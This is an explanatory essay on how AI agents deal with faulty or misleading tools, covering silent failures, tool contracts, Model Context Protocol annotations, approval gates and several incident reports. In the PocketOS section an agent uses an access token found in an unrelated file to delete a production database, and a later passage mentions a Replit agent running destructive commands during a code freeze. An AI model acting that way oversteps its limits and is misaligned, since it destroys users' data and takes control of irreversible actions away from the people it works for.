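# How AI agents should reason about the unreliability of their own tools

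## Tool calls, their returns and their side effects

An AI agent is a language model that acts through programs called tools. The model itself can only produce text, so developers connect it to tools that can, for example, look up today's exchange rate, count the rows of a database or delete a file. A tool call is the agent's request to run a tool with given arguments, and the return is the data or message the agent gets back. Tidying a mailbox or booking a trip can take dozens of calls, and the agent chooses each one based on what earlier calls returned.

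### What the agent sees of a call

Before its first call, the agent receives a definition of each tool. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, a definition contains a name, usually a plain-language description, and a schema that lists the arguments and their types. To use a weather lookup that takes a city as its one argument, for example, the agent writes a structured request containing the tool's name and "Lisbon". The agent only writes the request. The surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, which the model then rereads before continuing. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this loop for the company's Claude models and notes that Claude "never receives your implementation", only the schema and the result.

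A tool's implementation is the code that runs when the agent calls it. This code may query a database, call other services and write to a log, but the agent learns of these actions only if the programmer included them in the return. The agent also doesn't see most of the state that a call changes. After a call that deletes a file, for example, it sees only a line of text such as "deleted". To learn more about the disk, it must make another call, and it again sees only what that call returns.

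Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) point out in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that a tool's failure reaches the model only as text in the conversation history. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's server mark a return as an error with the isError flag, but some software has to detect the failure before it can set the flag. The protocol also allows a schema for the return, but this is of limited help because it fixes only the shape of the data. If the right count is 40 and the tool returns 4,000, the return still satisfies a schema that requires a whole number.

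### Reads, writes and contracts

A side effect is any change a call makes outside its return. Programmers use the term for intended changes as well as unwanted ones. When an agent sends an email, for example, the message in the recipient's inbox is a side effect. A write is a call meant to change something, and a read is a call that only retrieves information.

A tool call that looks like it only retrieves information can also have side effects. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, lists web requests that contain sensitive user data as side effects, along with purchases, sent emails and deleted files. An agent may see fetching a page as only reading it, but the request gives the website's operator any data it contains.

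Developers using the Model Context Protocol can label a tool to show whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive and whether it is safe to call again (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). These labels are hints, not guarantees, and client software must distrust them unless they come from a trusted server. By default, an unlabelled tool is assumed to write, possibly destroy data and be unsafe to repeat. Many servers ship without labels, and some clients ignore this cautious default.

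A tool's contract is its makers' promise about the conditions the tool needs, the result it gives and the changes it makes. A precondition must be true before the call, and a postcondition should be true after it. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated household robot whose "Pickup" action succeeds only if three preconditions hold: the object is in view, it is within reach, and the robot's hand is empty. The obvious postcondition is that the robot now holds the object. A complete contract would add that everything else in the kitchen stays where it was. Writers of documentation tend to leave this second postcondition to common sense, and it is the one that an unexpected side effect violates.

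### Loud and silent failures

A loud failure comes with an error message, while a silent failure is a wrong return or side effect without one. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, distinguishes them by what the agent can read. A timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter gives the agent an error message, but a corrupted value of the right type and shape does not. Either kind of failure can affect the return or the side effect, which makes four cases.

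| | With an error message | Without an error message |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong return** | A weather lookup gives "service unavailable" where the forecast should be. | A mailbox search gives the first 50 of 300 matching messages as if there were no more. |
| **Wrong side effect** | A file transfer stops with "connection lost" after moving half of a photo folder. | A calendar tool reports "meeting moved" after moving every meeting in the weekly series. |

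An error message often indicates what the agent should do next. In Woo and colleagues' scheme, the agent should repeat the same call after a dropped connection, correct the argument when a required field is empty, and stop and tell the user when it is denied permission. But a write that returns an error may still have changed something, as with the half-moved photo folder, and Woo and colleagues add that a timeout alone does not establish that the write failed.

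Silent failures give the agent no such prompt. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, describes an interface that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then reports as "the records". This partial return looks complete. In what the audit calls silent amplification, a limit that does little harm in the database leads to a false statement when the agent treats the partial return as the full set.

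Other silent returns are complete but wrong. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) imagine such a case in *RITE*, a benchmark built from e-commerce workflows. A user mostly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. After an update, the profiling tool labels the user's interest "blockchain" instead of "local sports". The new label is plausible and fits the schema.

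The form of a tool call can determine whether a mistake produces an error or goes unnoticed. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks an editing tool to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file that has since shifted by one line. The tool overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. If the agent had quoted the text it wanted to replace, the tool would have found the right place or returned an error.

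Sometimes an agent cannot detect a failure from the return, however carefully it reads it. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, describe an agent that queries a catalogue for the number of samples matching two conditions. The agent uses a filter name that is slightly wrong in the documentation. The catalogue's software ignores the unknown name, counts the samples that match the other condition, and returns the number with status 200, the web's code for success. Only a further query can expose the fault. Zhang and colleagues similarly left outdated values out of their benchmark because an agent can recognise one only with earlier or dated evidence, which it does not have. Whether a failure is "silent" therefore depends on what the agent can observe, and an engineer reading the server's code might spot the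 same fault at once.

Dip and colleagues probed 15 public research services and found at least one silent fault in 11 of them. In Kraishan's tests, models treated silent faults as problems in 58.8% of trials, compared with 91.3% for loud faults.

A tool's output can deviate from the correct one without counting as a failure. Sun and colleagues call an error critical when d(o, o*) > ε, where o is the tool's output, o* is the correct output, d(o, o*) is the distance between them, and ε is the deviation beyond which the agent performs worse on the task than it would have with o*. If the task concerns a tomato, an object detector that mistakes the tomato for an apple makes the agent fail the task, but the same detector can misidentify the bread without doing harm.

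"Tools Fail: Detecting Silent Errors in Faulty Tools" was an early paper on tools that return wrong output without an error message. According to the paper, most recovery methods of the time assumed that accurate inputs guarantee flawless outputs and that errors come with explicit signals. In one experiment, five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, received 300 arithmetic problems along with the output of a calculator rigged to give wrong answers without warning. Every model was less accurate than it had been with no calculator. The drop ranged from 6.6 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 (90.3% to 83.7%) to 62.6 points for GPT-3.5 (85.3% to 22.7%).

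### Three causes that look alike

A user who gets a wrong number from an agent cannot tell from the number alone where it came from. It has at least three possible sources, and each requires a different fix.

The agent may have passed wrong arguments. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of agent failures, lists wrong values, names and types among recurring errors. It also cites a study in which users left out something the tool required, and models tended to make up a plausible value instead of asking for it.

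An agent may also misunderstand a tool that works as documented. If a search is documented to return 50 results per page, and the agent takes the first page for the full list, the mistake is the agent's. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) has separate failure categories for operating the correct tool incorrectly and for misinterpreting the results, errors or status that a tool returns.

The remaining possibility is that the tool itself was wrong, meaning its implementation departs from its contract. Ordinary programming mistakes can cause this. Zhang and colleagues emphasize that the business data, the code or the deployed version may change between the day developers build the agent and the day it runs. Some tools, such as object detectors, are learned models, which Sun and colleagues treat as inherently liable to err, even on perfect input. Their list of causes, which differs a little from the one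 here, consists of tool input, the tool, and context, by which they mean missing knowledge of the surroundings, such as what is inside a closed cupboard.

An agent has its own request and the documentation, so it can in principle catch a wrong argument or a misreading by rereading them. It has no such access to the tool's implementation, which makes faulty tools a separate problem and hard to diagnose.

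The probes by Dip and colleagues show how hard it can be to tell whether the agent, the documentation or the service caused an error. They sent each service filter names that someone might plausibly guess, for example "organism=human" to NCBI, a US provider of biological databases, which expects "human[orgn]" inside the search term. Ten of the 15 services answered at least one such request with a success code and the unfiltered count, in the worst case 691 times too large. The response is the same whether the agent guessed the name, and so passed a wrong argument, or correctly followed faulty documentation. In either case, one could also fairly blame the service for accepting a name it does not recognise, since the other services reject unknown names with an error.

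This also qualifies a generalisation in *Tools Fail*. Sun and colleagues expected malformed inputs usually to trigger error messages and tools' own mistakes usually to produce none, with exceptions such as ambiguous search queries. When services are this permissive, an agent cannot assume that its arguments were right just because it saw no error. It also cannot easily tell whether to change its arguments or switch tools, because that depends on whether it misread what it was told or the tool is broken.

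### An example: purge_drafts

In an invented example, an employee asks an agent to remove all drafts older than 90 days from the content system for the company's website. According to its documentation, the tool purge_drafts(before_date) deletes drafts last edited before the given date. On 5 December 2026 the agent calls it with 2026-09-06. The tool returns "212 drafts deleted", and the agent reports that the job is done.

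When the implementation deletes a draft, it also deletes the images and PDF files attached to it. The programmer presumably wanted to save space and forgot that a draft and a published page can share a file. Several public pages are now missing pictures.

The agent chose the right argument and read the documentation correctly. The return is true, and the stated postcondition holds because the old drafts are gone. The failure is a wrong side effect on published pages, which produced no error message and would not show up in a fresh list of the remaining drafts. Nothing the agent had read gave it reason to expect this change, so it makes little difference to the agent if the tool does what its programmer wrote and only the documentation is incomplete.

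One approach to the call is to rely on the documentation until something breaks, since checks take time and further calls, and an agent that doubts everything will finish very little. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, takes a similar approach to established programming tools. It allows Claude to trust what such a tool returns unless there is "clear evidence it is faulty". A company's in-house purge_drafts may not count as well established. A more serious problem is that the clear evidence in this case is a visitor's complaint about a missing picture, and by then the files may be beyond recovery.

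The other answer is to treat every tool's documentation as a prediction about what the code will do until the agent has looked at the outcome. OpenAI leans this way. It tells its assistant to evaluate whether a tool is trustworthy, to prefer steps that it can easily reverse, and to consider a backup or a dry run (a trial that reports changes without making them) before an irreversible one. One of its worked examples resembles the drafts case. A user asks the assistant to get rid of old promotional emails, and the recommended reply offers to archive them instead, so that the user can get them back. The stated worry is that the assistant will make a mistake, so the example supports caution about deletion more than doubt about the tool.

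Taken literally, the second answer is hard to apply because the agent can test its hypothesis only with more tools, whose implementations are just as hidden from it. The agent would also have to think of opening a published page after deleting drafts, and the documentation of purge_drafts gives it no reason to do that.

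## Incidents in which a tool did what its agent did not expect

The purge_drafts case is invented, but users have reported agents deleting real files and databases in similar ways. Most of the well-known incidents are poor examples of faulty tools, because the tool usually did about what its makers intended and the agent was wrong about what it was deleting. The clearer examples of silent tool failure are a database outage from 2017, before AI agents, and a bug report on a developer forum.

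### PocketOS: a delete call on the wrong volume

On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the events about a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was working in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it found a mismatched credential. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a unit of disk storage) at Railway, the company's hosting provider. In a file unrelated to its task, it found an access token that Crane had created for adding and removing web domains. The agent used this token to send Railway a single volumeDelete request with the ID of a volume that held the production data. When customers arrived to pick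 up cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of them.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would be "scoped to staging only". It said it had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume ID, and had not read Railway's documentation on the subject. If that account is right, a single query before the deletion to see which environments and services used the volume would probably have exposed the mistake. Reading the deletion call's response, which neither Crane nor Railway published, would not have helped, because a message confirming that the volume was gone would have been true.

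Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The request had a valid token, so Railway's programming interface (API) executed it as it would for any script. Crane writes that Railway offers no way to limit what a token can do, but Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a workspace or a project, and says this one had access to the whole account, the widest level available. Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Both accounts imply that a token made for managing domains could delete a production database.

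Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane quotes Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and at first had to restore a copy that was three months old. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* quotes Crane as saying on the Sunday that Railway's chief executive got the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Crane's original statement predates the recovery, so anyone who reads only that statement will think PocketOS lost three months of data for good.

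Railway's API could have surprised a careful user because it deleted volumes immediately, while volumes deleted through the dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours. But nothing in the agent's explanation suggests that it was counting on those 48 hours. The PocketOS incident involved a misread target and excessive permissions, not a faulty tool.

Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that API deletions now also have the 48-hour window. This led to the opposite misunderstanding. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a user, meirelon, complained that delete calls returned success but had no effect, since the volume still appeared in the list. By the time Railway answered that the deletion had worked and that volumes holding data stay visible until the window closes, meirelon had repeated the calls several times. The return was correct, but meirelon misinterpreted the read-back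 (looking at the list after the write) because they did not know what a successful deletion should look like.

### Claude Code: 614 folders that were links

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the deletion took 103 seconds. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the story, the developer was repairing software that analyses historical data on stock options, and had told the agent to copy the necessary files, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone.

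Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last one involved rebuilding the test copy, which contained 614 entries that looked like folders but were links to the live files. When the agent cleared out the test copy, the deletion followed the links and removed about 55,550 files, only about 7,300 of which were supposed to be deleted.

*Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, on the French site Developpez.com, traces the loss to a clean-up script that the agent had written and that failed to recognise certain Windows links. The agent apparently expected the script to delete only inside the copy. It could have noticed the problem by counting the files due for deletion, since the total was more than seven times what it should have been, but only if the count followed links in the same way as the deletion. A counting command that stopped at each link would have given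 roughly 7,300, and the agent would have gone ahead with more confidence. Listing the links would have been a safer check, but the agent would have needed to suspect that a copy might contain some.

The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository, which stores earlier versions of the files. Git's index survived, but the stored contents and the history did not, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the files. An agent that looked only at this list might have concluded that the files were recoverable. The agent in this incident noticed the damage and told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something.

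It is unclear whether this was a faulty tool. The script was defective, but the agent wrote it. If the tool is instead the Windows command the script used, it may have worked as documented, and the agent may have misunderstood how it treats links. The retellings omit the command's name, so this remains uncertain.

### Gemini CLI: a folder that may never have existed

Gemini CLI is Google's coding agent for the command line. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was trying it out, asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the files there into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) reports that the agent correctly said it could not rename its own working folder and suggested creating the new folder first. It ran mkdir, the command that creates a folder, then moved the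 files, and treated both steps as successful. When Gupta looked for the new folder, it was not there, and the agent could not find the files.

According to Gupta, mkdir failed and the agent did not notice. When the destination of a Windows move command does not exist, the command renames the file to the destination's name. Moving many files would then give each the same name, and each would overwrite the one before. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* gives the same account, in which the moves "overwrote all but one file".

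This mechanism is doubtful. Gupta wrote the analysis with the help of AI and admitted to "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows commands work. In a Hacker News thread reproduced on the site frontpage, three programmers could not find the behaviour in the Microsoft documentation that Gupta had linked to. One commenter wrote that Windows gives an error when told to move several files to a folder that does not exist, while another wrote that it creates the folder. Another pointed out that if Gupta were right, one file with the new name should have survived, but the log shows no such file. Another suggested that mkdir failed because the new folder would have been outside the project folder, to which Gemini CLI confines its work. The commenters did not settle the matter.

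If mkdir returned an error and the agent overlooked it, the agent misread a working tool. If mkdir failed without an error, as the agent later guessed, the tool was faulty. The harness may also have failed to pass on an error that mkdir produced. One commenter in the frontpage thread had seen coding agents that did not know whether a terminal command had failed, or that received output too truncated to be useful.

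Whichever explanation is right, listing the parent folder after mkdir would have shown whether the new folder existed. WinBuzzer reports that Gupta complained the agent never did such a check. But after the loss, the agent wrote that security constraints prevented it from searching outside the project folder. If that is true, it had been writing to a place it could not read. It could have created the new folder inside the project, where it could check.

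### GitLab: backups that had stopped working

On 31 January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a code-hosting company, accidentally deleted its main database, and the company then discovered that its regular backups did not exist. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains how both failures happened. No AI agent was involved, but the engineers, like an agent, had to infer what their programs were doing from very little output.

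GitLab kept a primary database and a secondary copy. When heavy load stopped the copying between them, the engineers had to empty the secondary's data directory and run pg_basebackup, which copies everything over from the primary. The program seemed to hang and printed nothing useful. One engineer suspected that earlier attempts had left files behind, and decided to empty the directory again. But pg_basebackup was behaving normally. It waits silently until the primary starts to send data, which neither GitLab's own instructions nor the official documentation made clear.

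The engineer then ran the deletion on the primary instead of the secondary. The two machines had almost the same name, db1.cluster.gitlab.com and db2.cluster.gitlab.com. The engineer noticed after a second or two and stopped the command. According to the notes that GitLab (2017) published the next day, about 4.5 GB of some 300 GB was left. As at PocketOS, the deletion tool worked correctly on the wrong target, and checking the machine's name would have prevented the mistake.

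The backups failed for a different reason. Every 24 hours, a job was supposed to export the database with pg_dump and upload the file to Amazon's storage service. GitLab's software chose the version of pg_dump by checking the database's data directory, but the job ran on a server without one, so the software defaulted to version 9.2. The database was on version 9.6, and pg_dump stops with an error when the versions differ this much. The job emailed its errors, but the receiving mail server rejected the messages because they lacked a signature required by DMARC, an email authentication standard. The engineers found the storage empty when they went to fetch a backup.

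Each part of this chain behaved more or less as designed, and pg_dump did report an error when it failed. But the error never reached anyone, and GitLab describes the backup procedure as having "failed silently". The nightly job as a whole was a faulty tool because it produced no backup and gave its owners no sign of trouble, so they assumed it had succeeded.

Opening the storage folder once would have revealed the problem, and a trial restoration would have been a stronger test. GitLab explains that nobody tested the procedure because nobody was responsible for it. The company had also not enabled Azure disk snapshots for its database servers, because it assumed its other backup procedures were sufficient. It recovered most of its data only because an engineer had happened to take a snapshot about six hours earlier for an unrelated test. Copying the data back took around 18 hours. GitLab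 estimates that it lost about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts.

An agent that deletes something because "there is a backup" is in the same position as GitLab's engineers. It is relying on another program to have written the backup earlier, and it has not seen what that program returned.

### A search tool that finds nothing

In *[BUG/Windows] grep_search returns false 0 results with absolute file paths (Workaround included)*, a user on Google's developer forum describes a fault in grep_search, a tool that a coding agent uses to search for text in a project's files. If the agent gives it an absolute path (the full address of a file on the disk), the tool returns zero results and no error, even when the text is there. The agent uses absolute paths unless told otherwise, so it encounters the fault by default.

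An agent that receives "0 results" will reasonably conclude that a function does not exist. According to the user, it then starts inventing code or destroying existing code. The agent understands the result correctly and reasons validly from it, but the result is false. The agent can quickly check the tool by searching the same file for a word it has already seen there. If this also returns nothing, the agent knows that the search is broken and can open the file instead.

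A second report from the same forum, *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files* by the user _Z11, is harder to interpret. It says that after a rewrite by Antigravity, Google's coding tool, the Undo function did nothing and showed no error. If the report is accurate, this silent failure is especially serious because people rely on Undo after something else has gone wrong. But the person who replied could not reproduce the problem and asked for the exact prompt, the software version and any logs. Undo may have been broken, or it may never have covered changes made by an outside command.

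### Sorting the cases by cause

The table groups the incidents by the three causes from the previous section: a wrong argument, a misunderstood tool and a faulty tool. It splits the GitLab outage in two because the deletion and the missing backups had separate causes.

| Incident | Most likely cause | Was the tool faulty? |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, 2026 | Wrong argument: the ID of a volume with production data, sent with a token that allowed too much | No |
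| Claude Code, 2026 | Misunderstood tool: the agent did not expect the deletion to follow links | Only if the agent's own script counts as the tool |
| Gemini CLI, 2025 | Unknown: an overlooked error, a lost error or a silent failure | Possibly |
| GitLab's deletion, 2017 | Wrong argument: the right command on the wrong machine | No |
| GitLab's backups, 2017 | Faulty tool: the nightly job made no backup, and its error emails never arrived | Yes, taking the job as a whole |
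| grep_search | Faulty tool: a false "0 results" for a valid path | Yes, if the user's report is right |

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed to question its own assumption about what the volume was. Doubting Railway's API would not have helped, because the API carried out the request as sent. The same check often guards against both mistaken assumptions and faulty tools. For example, looking up what a volume contains before deleting it protects against a wrong ID and against a delete command that removes more than its documentation describes. Checking important writes is therefore worthwhile even if tools are rarely faulty.

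A token that could only manage domains would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, whatever the agent believed. Restricting permissions would not have helped in the grep_search incident, because the agent was allowed to search the file.

### What incident reports can't show

The number of articles about an incident is weak evidence that its facts are well established. TechRadar published two pieces on the Claude Code deletion two days apart, including Fadilpašić's (2026) *'I broke something'*, and the Ukrainian and French articles covered the same story. All of them are based on one developer's Reddit post, which is no longer there. The AI Incident Database's entry on Gemini CLI lists only one news report, from WinBuzzer, which relies on Gupta's disputed analysis.

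Incident databases can also group different problems together. OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) is an entry in a monitor that automatically collects news about AI incidents. Its machine-written summary treats the deletion of user files and separate security flaws that could allow data theft as one event. The AI Incident Database's list of incidents similar to Gupta's includes one in which an agent from the company Replit ran destructive commands on a production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The harm was similar, but the Replit agent had reportedly acted without authorization, which is a different problem from misjudging what a command will do.

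Even first-hand accounts of an incident can change. In its notes from the day after the outage, GitLab mentioned backup files "only a few bytes in size", but in its postmortem nine days later it said the storage was empty.

The agent's own explanation is weak evidence of what it expected. One commenter in the frontpage thread argues that a model asked why it did something only imitates a person answering. Another replies that the model can at least reread the session log, often faster than the user can. On either view, the PocketOS "confession" is better treated as a summary of the log than as an account of what the agent was thinking at the time.

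Even with a larger collection of such stories, we could not estimate how often tools surprise agents. That would require knowing the total number of calls, and successful calls are rarely reported. The failures that are reported tend to be dramatic. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* combines a large loss with an irony that makes it easy to retell. A search that wrongly returns nothing is less likely to be reported because it has neither.

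Selection of this kind also distorts the mix of causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents suffer 10,000 failures, of which 9,000 are false returns from faulty tools and 1,000 are deletions of the wrong thing. If users notice and report one in 1,000 of the false returns but one in ten of the deletions, the public record will contain 9 false returns and 100 mistaken deletions. Faulty tools would then appear to cause about 8% of failures, when their true share is 90%. With different reporting rates, the true share could instead be below 8%. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how common faulty tools are from the fact that mistaken deletions dominate the famous cases.

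## Where tool documentation and tool behaviour part

The better a tool's documentation matches its code, the more an agent should rely on the documentation. Programmers have long had a precise way to describe this match.

### Design by contract

In the 1980s Bertrand Meyer, the designer of the programming language Eiffel, proposed an approach he called design by contract, which treats each routine in a program as a supplier and the code that calls it as a client. The caller must make the preconditions true, and in exchange the routine must make the postconditions true. Meyer also used invariants, conditions that must hold before and after every call.

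A contract of this kind also determines where a bug is. If a precondition was false, the bug is in the caller, and the routine doesn't have to satisfy its postconditions. If the preconditions were true and a postcondition is false afterwards, the bug is in the routine.

For purge_drafts, the precondition could be that before_date is a valid date in the past. The postcondition could be that drafts last edited before that date are gone and all others remain. Neither covers the missing pictures, but an invariant could cover them by requiring that every file used by a published page exists.

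Eiffel programmers write these conditions into the code, and the computer can check them while the program runs. With a check on the invariant, the purge_drafts call would have returned an error instead of "212 drafts deleted". The pictures might still have been lost, but the agent would have known at once.

Agents' tools rarely come with checks that enforce their documented contracts. A schema can enforce the names and types of the arguments, but these are a small part of the precondition. The rest of the contract is usually prose that no program checks, so it can stay wrong for years.

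### How a description fails as a contract

The description of purge_drafts omits the fact that the tool also deletes attachments. This is an easy mistake because people tend to describe what a tool is for and leave out its side effects. In business systems, one update can also start workflows that the update tool's description doesn't mention.

A description can also be out of date. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a package that teaches agents to draw charts with D3, a JavaScript library. The package's documentation gives the library's version as 6 in one passage and 7.9.0 in another. An agent that follows the wrong passage will write code for the wrong version.

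According to the same package's documentation, one kind of layout must start from fixed positions and stop after a fixed number of steps, so that the same data always gives the same picture. The accompanying script enforces neither condition. An agent that runs it gets no warning that the next run may produce a different picture from the same data.

Finally, the text may describe the wrong program. Many tools are wrappers, which pass the agent's request to an existing service and repackage the response. If the developer copies the service's description, the copy will list features and data that the wrapper leaves out. An agent that learned about the service from its public website during training can also expect those features and data, even if the wrapper's description is accurate.

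### The ToolUniverse audit

In September 2026, *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* looked for such gaps in ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific databases and software. The auditors randomly selected 63 of these resources, which had more than 285 wrappers in total. For each resource, they gave a coding agent the manuals, release notes, reported bugs and descriptions of the website and the API. The agent then listed apparent inconsistencies among the website, the API and the wrapper.

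Each suspected fault became a test question with concrete inputs, such as the catalogue number of a particular protein. A second agent answered the question using the tool. The question didn't mention the suspected fault, so the agent had no special reason to look for it. The auditors tried four more questions if the fault appeared in the first run, and two more if it didn't. A model judged the runs, and two authors then checked 198 test cases by hand, covering 15 of the 63 resources.

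Of the 91 confirmed failures, 52 arose in the services' APIs and 25 in the wrappers. The most common problem, with 38 occurrences, was missing data or fields.

One of the wrapper failures concerns ClinVar, a public archive of genetic variants and their links to disease. Laboratories submit their own classifications of a variant, and ClinVar combines some of them into an overall classification. Its API returns a field showing which submissions count towards it, but the ToolUniverse wrapper drops this field. An agent asked which laboratories' evidence supports the overall classification gets a list of submissions and cannot tell which ones contributed.

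The website for AMPSphere, a catalogue of peptides that may kill microbes, shows the predicted probability that a peptide is active against microbes and the probability that it damages red blood cells. The API omits both, so an agent that uses it to look up a peptide receives a normal-looking record without the two numbers that a drug researcher might care about most.

Every test began with a suspected fault, so, as the auditors stress, the 91 failures in 198 cases are not an estimate of how often scientific tools fail. The paper also describes the 15 resources inconsistently, in one place as randomly selected and in another as chosen for their documented candidate failures.

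Not every confirmed failure contradicts the tool's documentation, either. If AMPSphere's API documentation never listed the two probabilities, the API worked as documented, and the mistake was to expect it to match the website. The audit is better evidence that respected databases have such gaps, and that agents fail to mention them, than that tools contradict their documentation. The auditors noticed that their agent generally told the user about obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often did not mention that results might be cut short.

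### Errors in written skills

A mismatch between documentation and code does not always cause a failure. Fan and colleagues studied 575 agent skills, which are folders of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent opens when a task requires them. They confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies, and about two thirds of the skills had at least one.

To test the effects of these inconsistencies, the researchers built 49 tasks, each around a single inconsistency in a real skill, and made a copy of the skill with only that inconsistency repaired. Three models attempted every task three times with the original skill and three times with the repaired one, giving 441 pairs of runs. A program checked the results. The researchers attributed a failure to the inconsistency only if the paired run with the repaired skill passed the same check.

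| What happened with the original skill | Pairs of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent followed the error and failed | 97 (22%) |
| The error took effect, but the agent still passed | 155 (35%) |
| The agent avoided the faulty part, or used it without harm | 86 (20%) |
| The agent failed with both versions | 103 (23%) |

The 22% probably understates the harm somewhat, since the repaired skill reduced the number of failed checks in 38 of the 103 double failures. But the researchers designed the tasks so that the agent would run into the error, and many of the 1,182 inconsistencies would never come up in ordinary work.

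The study recorded what the agents did but not why. A plausible explanation for the recoveries is that an agent can open a skill's files and run its scripts. If a script crashes, or its output does not fit the instructions, the agent can check the script against the instructions and rewrite it. Even so, the runs that recovered spent an average of 12.3 turns, or 28% of the run, on the wrong path.

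The types of error fit this explanation. When the documentation and the code contradicted each other, agents recovered in 13 of 18 cases. The largest group of failures, 41 of the 97, came from documentation that described something the code never did, which left agents with nothing in the code to compare with the description.

Claude Haiku 4.5 failed because it followed the error in 30% of its runs, compared with 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All three models in the study were small or fast, so the strongest current models may recover more often.

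This is only partly reassuring about tools in general. The agent cannot read the code of purge_drafts because it runs on someone else's server. Fan and colleagues also excluded faults in external services. By default, they set aside cases where the code does more than its documentation describes, because they considered these usually benign. The deletion of attached files is one such case.

Even a flawed skill was much better than none. Haiku passed 53% of the checks without a skill, 74% with the flawed original and 88% with the repaired version. For tool descriptions, the benefit can be smaller. When Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the documentation from a set of tools in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, GPT-4o's task completion fell only from 64.9% to 62.4%. They suggest that such models infer what a tool does from its name and parameter names. An agent that did this with purge_drafts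 would conclude that the tool deletes drafts, and would be no more likely to think of the pictures.

### The Model Context Protocol's four annotations

The Model Context Protocol has four yes-or-no labels for tools, which software can act on more easily than prose. It gives an example of how a client, the software that connects the agent to the tool, might use each label.

| Annotation | What "true" means | If the developer omits it | What a client might do if it is true |
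|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | false | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| destructiveHint | The tool's changes may destroy something, not just add to it | true | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside systems or people | true | Treat the output as possibly untrustworthy |

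During the design of tool annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the creators of the Model Context Protocol, asked how a client could use an annotation it cannot trust. The eventual compromise let each client decide how much weight to give an annotation. According to the specification, as quoted in *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), clients "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". The protocol's C# reference page, *Class ToolAnnotations*, goes further and tells clients never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

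This rule deals with dishonest servers better than with mistaken ones. A company may have good reason to trust its own content system, but purge_drafts may still have the wrong label because its programmer misunderstood the code. The test of trust is also weak in practice, since most clients trust any server the user has installed.

Useful labels are also scarce. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports a census of 98,291 tools on servers in the protocol's official registry. Developers had set destructiveHint on 65.8% of them, but the label does not apply to tools also marked read-only. Only 12.9% of the tools had a destructiveHint that applied, and 3.1% declared a destructive operation. The annotations also do not describe protections inside a tool, such as idempotency keys, which stop a service from carrying out the same request twice.

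### What a wrong label does to a safety gate

A safety gate is a program that decides whether a tool call may run at once or has to wait, for example for the user's approval. If the gate relies on annotations, a harmless tool marked destructive only leads to an unnecessary question. It is more serious when a destructive tool is marked read-only, because the call runs without any question and the gate has no other information that could reveal the mistake.

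Yao and colleagues paired each of 269 destructive tools from the official registry with 25 open-source applications that run agents, and checked whether a person has to approve the call under default settings. In 60.7% of the pairs, the call needs no approval. If every application asked for approval unless a tool was labelled read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4%. In the remaining pairs, the tool is labelled as safe although the researchers judged it destructive.

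The estimate supports the protocol's cautious defaults, because most of the improvement comes from asking about unlabelled tools. But among tools that the researchers' software wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs in which the user gets a question would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. People who answer that many unnecessary questions may stop reading them.

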